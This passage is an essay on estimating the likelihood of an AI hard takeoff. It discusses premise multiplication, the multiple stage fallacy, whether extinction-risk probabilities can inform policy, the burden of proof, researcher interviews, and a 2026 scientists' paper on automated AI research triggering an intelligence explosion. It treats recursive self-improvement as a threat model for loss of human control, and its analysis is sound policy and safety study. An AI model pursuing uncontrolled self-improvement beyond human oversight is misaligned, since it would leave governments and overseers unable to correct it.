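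A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 30 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 49 percent, compared with 70 percent for one alone. But arguments for a hard takeoff are seldom independent. The arguments from growth equations and from human evolution both assume that better minds are much better at improving minds, so one discovery could undermine both.

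### Multiplying the premises

One way to estimate how likely an argument is to be sound is to multiply the probabilities of its premises. Apart from definitions and arithmetic, Chalmers's argument needs about six premises to reach a hard takeoff: people build human-level AI, their method is extendible, better systems are proportionately better at design, skill at AI research carries over to other work, nothing intervenes, and each generation takes little time. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 74 percent.

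Modest doubts about each premise therefore add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. For all six to hold with 90 percent probability, each needs a probability of more than 98 percent. But the conclusion becomes negligible, with a probability below 1 percent, only if the premises average about 46 percent or less, or if one of them is almost certainly false.

This calculation is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Before the 2016 American election, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, which multiplied to less than 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), suggests that Silver had not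 imagined how strong a candidate Trump would look after passing the earlier stages.

Reluctance to sound overconfident makes this worse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that the markets' figure implied roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Someone who refuses to give numbers that high can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80 percent each multiply to about 11 percent. The multiplication is still valid, but the person doing it has to be willing to call a stage 98 percent likely when the evidence supports that.

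The premises of a hard takeoff probably depend on one another too. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI can find ways around whatever slows research down. If it can, each of the six premises is 95 percent likely, and if it can't, each is 35 percent likely. Each premise then has an 80 percent chance on its own, as before, but the chance that all six hold is 55 percent instead of 26 percent. Premises can also work against each other. If companies use more efficient methods to train ever larger models, they may keep improving AI quickly but still take a long time to produce each generation.

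Several routes may also lead to a hard takeoff. Suppose that self-improvement has a 26 percent chance of causing one, and the simple brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects has a 10 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 33 percent. Seven independent routes at 10 percent each already give a 52 percent chance, so a supporter can make a takeoff look likely by listing more routes, just as a critic can make it look unlikely by listing more stages. The lists are useful for finding where people disagree, but the reliability of any total depends on the judgements used to calculate it.

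### Can such numbers guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Most of their reasons apply equally to a hard takeoff. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither a suitable reference class nor an accepted theory, so can only offer a personal guess.

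These guesses vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median forecasting specialist gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

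We can't settle who is right about a hard takeoff by comparing forecasters' records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Their forecasts differ only for events less likely than 1 percent, and by less than one percentage point. With one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better. This problem is less serious for someone who gives a hard takeoff a 20 percent chance, because forecasts of around 20 percent are easier to check on other questions. But a good record on elections, for example, would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a takeoff.

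They also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and "experts feel that the risk is 10 percent" is a poor one. They do support forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on employment, because people can check those within a few years.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. A 50 percent chance can describe a fair coin or a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. The number tells people how likely each outcome is, but they have to ask how much knowledge is behind it. A number is also clearer than "fairly unlikely", which one listener may take to mean 5 percent and another 25. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object to using very unreliable numbers to justify policy. Alexander's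 best evidence, the accuracy of leading forecasters, comes from more ordinary questions, such as whether a president will be impeached.

Hickman (2024) replies to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, where the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, while news articles contradicted one another. She also argues that people can use numbers to see why they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10 percent. A cyberattack that used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day might raise the first estimate to one in a thousand but the second only to 10.2 percent, because the second person already expected such an attack.

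Her numbers contain a mistake. The first person gives the attack a 1 percent chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, so their estimate today should be at least one in 100,000, not one in a million. But the mistake supports her case, because nobody could have found it if she had only written that both events were unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should treat a probability of a hard takeoff as a measurement. But a government that ignores the estimates and does nothing is also making a choice, and that choice makes sense only if the risk is low enough. A commenter on their essay adds that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk.

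Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by working out how likely a hard takeoff must be for a policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 billion dollars and would prevent 100 billion dollars of damage in a hard takeoff. The rule is worthwhile if the chance of a hard takeoff is above 1 percent. A ban that costs 30 billion dollars and prevents the same damage is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30 percent. Two people who put the chance at 2 percent and 25 percent should both accept the rule and reject the ban. The method works less well when the possible loss is human extinction, because people disagree even more about how large that loss would be than about the probability of a takeoff.

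### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Huw Price places it on those who dismiss the danger, arguing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals treat many patients for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be well, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts instead risk letting some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

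Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened its rubber seals. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The managers should have asked for strong evidence that launching was safe, but they put the burden of proof on the engineers instead. But the engineers had helped design the part they were worried about, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a hard takeoff.

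Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the people who want governments to restrict AI, since they are asking others to give something up. This is compatible with much of what Price says. Weak evidence can be enough to justify studying a danger, but banning a whole field of research requires much stronger evidence. The burden depends on the proposed action, so no single burden for "the hard takeoff claim" would suit both.

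The phrase "extraordinary claims" can mislead because people use it both for improbable claims and for claims that would have enormous consequences. Only improbable claims need unusually strong evidence. To raise a claim from a 1 percent chance to even odds, the evidence must be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Evidence that strong can be ordinary. The chance that a particular person wins a lottery may be one in ten million, but we usually believe a newspaper that names the winner, because it is so unlikely to print that name by mistake.

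Thorstad therefore needs a reason to think a hard takeoff is improbable before considering the arguments for it. The long history of gradual growth is such a reason, and AI going from human level to superintelligence in a week would depart from that history far more than if it took five years. But it would also be surprising if millions of fast AI researchers made no difference to the pace of research. Calling one of these claims extraordinary mostly restates a judgement about which past cases are relevant, and that judgement still needs an argument.

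### What persuades people inside the companies

AI researchers also disagree about the evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and the university researchers were more sceptical than those at companies.

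Company researchers relied heavily on what they had seen themselves. One recalled the state of AI two and four years earlier, and how people's arguments at the time that progress would stop had turned out to be false. Those at leading companies also said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Many academics had hardly considered the subject. They described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

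Company researchers and academics both have reasons to be wary of their own views. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the companies gain from impressing investors. Academics risk their reputations and perhaps their funding if they take an unfashionable idea seriously. Watching earlier objections fail is evidence against similar objections, but it is weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research, because nobody inside the companies had seen that either. Outsiders also couldn't examine most of what the company researchers had seen, although METR's later assessment of Anthropic made a little of it public.

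The study can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, about 14 percent, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to talk. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven because they had published relevant work. One person identified the themes in the interviews and no one else checked them, and an AI system sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as leading to exponential growth, and someone could expect that and still think a hard takeoff very unlikely.

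A larger study suggests that the disagreement is mostly about causes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction from AI rarely disagreed about current facts, but they differed over forecasts and what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do now but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but the finding helps explain why new results, such as a better test score, so often fail to change either side's mind. Both sides can accept the score and still disagree about what it will lead to.

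### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts still differed widely after a year of remarkable progress. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Three days later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

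The two forecasts concern different events, but they conflict. Patel expects AI to be better than people at everything by 2030, while Erdil gives even odds that full automation will take until 2040 or longer. Neither forecast is about a takeoff within a week. Patel expects AI researchers to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, after which AI would be as generally capable as people and would soon surpass them. That is close to the border between a hard and a soft takeoff, and too fast for most legislatures to keep up.

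Patel's case depends on AI research being easy to check. One critic objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since an AI may learn to score well on a test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Patel replied that some measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, aren't tied to any particular method. This also partly answers Reed, who doubts that AI can practise most valuable work inside a data centre. But learning an unfamiliar game is very different from learning to work at an unfamiliar company, and Patel himself says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and couldn't do his video editor's job.

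He also described a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main training stage than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill had suggested that a result like this would make an explosion look less likely. Patel draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because most of the gains came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. Both readings are reasonable, and choosing between them requires finding out whether AI systems can make such improvements by themselves.

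### A warning that the time to act may run out

On 28 September 2026, a group of prominent scientists published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, the group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity. The group warned that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

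GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* According to the summary, Anthropic reported that AI did 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Once AI can do all of this work, companies could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands they have now. The scientists cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

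*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report by Dong Jing, gives the calculation behind the scientists' most striking figure. Past data from three areas of AI research put r at about 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so a year's worth would take about five weeks. This result is conditional, like those in the growth model, and its weakest premise is that r stays the same. Ho and Whitfill estimated r at only 0.32 for a company with fixed computing power. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the scientists consider an explosion far from certain and name limited computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent it.

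Their case for acting now requires a real chance of an explosion, not a high probability of one, and good reason to think that governments couldn't prepare in time once it had started. They ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much of the research AI does, and develop ways to slow or stop an explosion. If a law takes two years to pass and the dangerous stage lasts six months, a government that waits for proof will pass the law too late.

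Someone could make much the same argument about any alarming story. They could claim that a new telescope will provoke an alien invasion, that nobody could respond once the ships arrived, and that we must therefore dismantle it today. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in AI policy. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk appears to justify drastic measures, although nobody can show that the risk is 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent.

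Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks they are guesses. Ord and colleagues give a better answer. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. The telescope story fails for the same reason, since we have no more reason to think a telescope would attract an invasion than to think it would help us prevent one. A hard takeoff does have a mechanism, and people can already observe parts of it, such as the share of AI research that AI does.

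A plausible mechanism is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show which ones are worthwhile. Stopping AI research would delay new medicines and might let a less careful developer take the lead, so justifying it requires a fairly high probability of a hard takeoff and good evidence that stopping would help. Requiring companies to report their generation times can be justified with a much lower probability and weaker evidence. If the reports showed for several years that each generation still took many months, governments could drop the requirement with very little lost.
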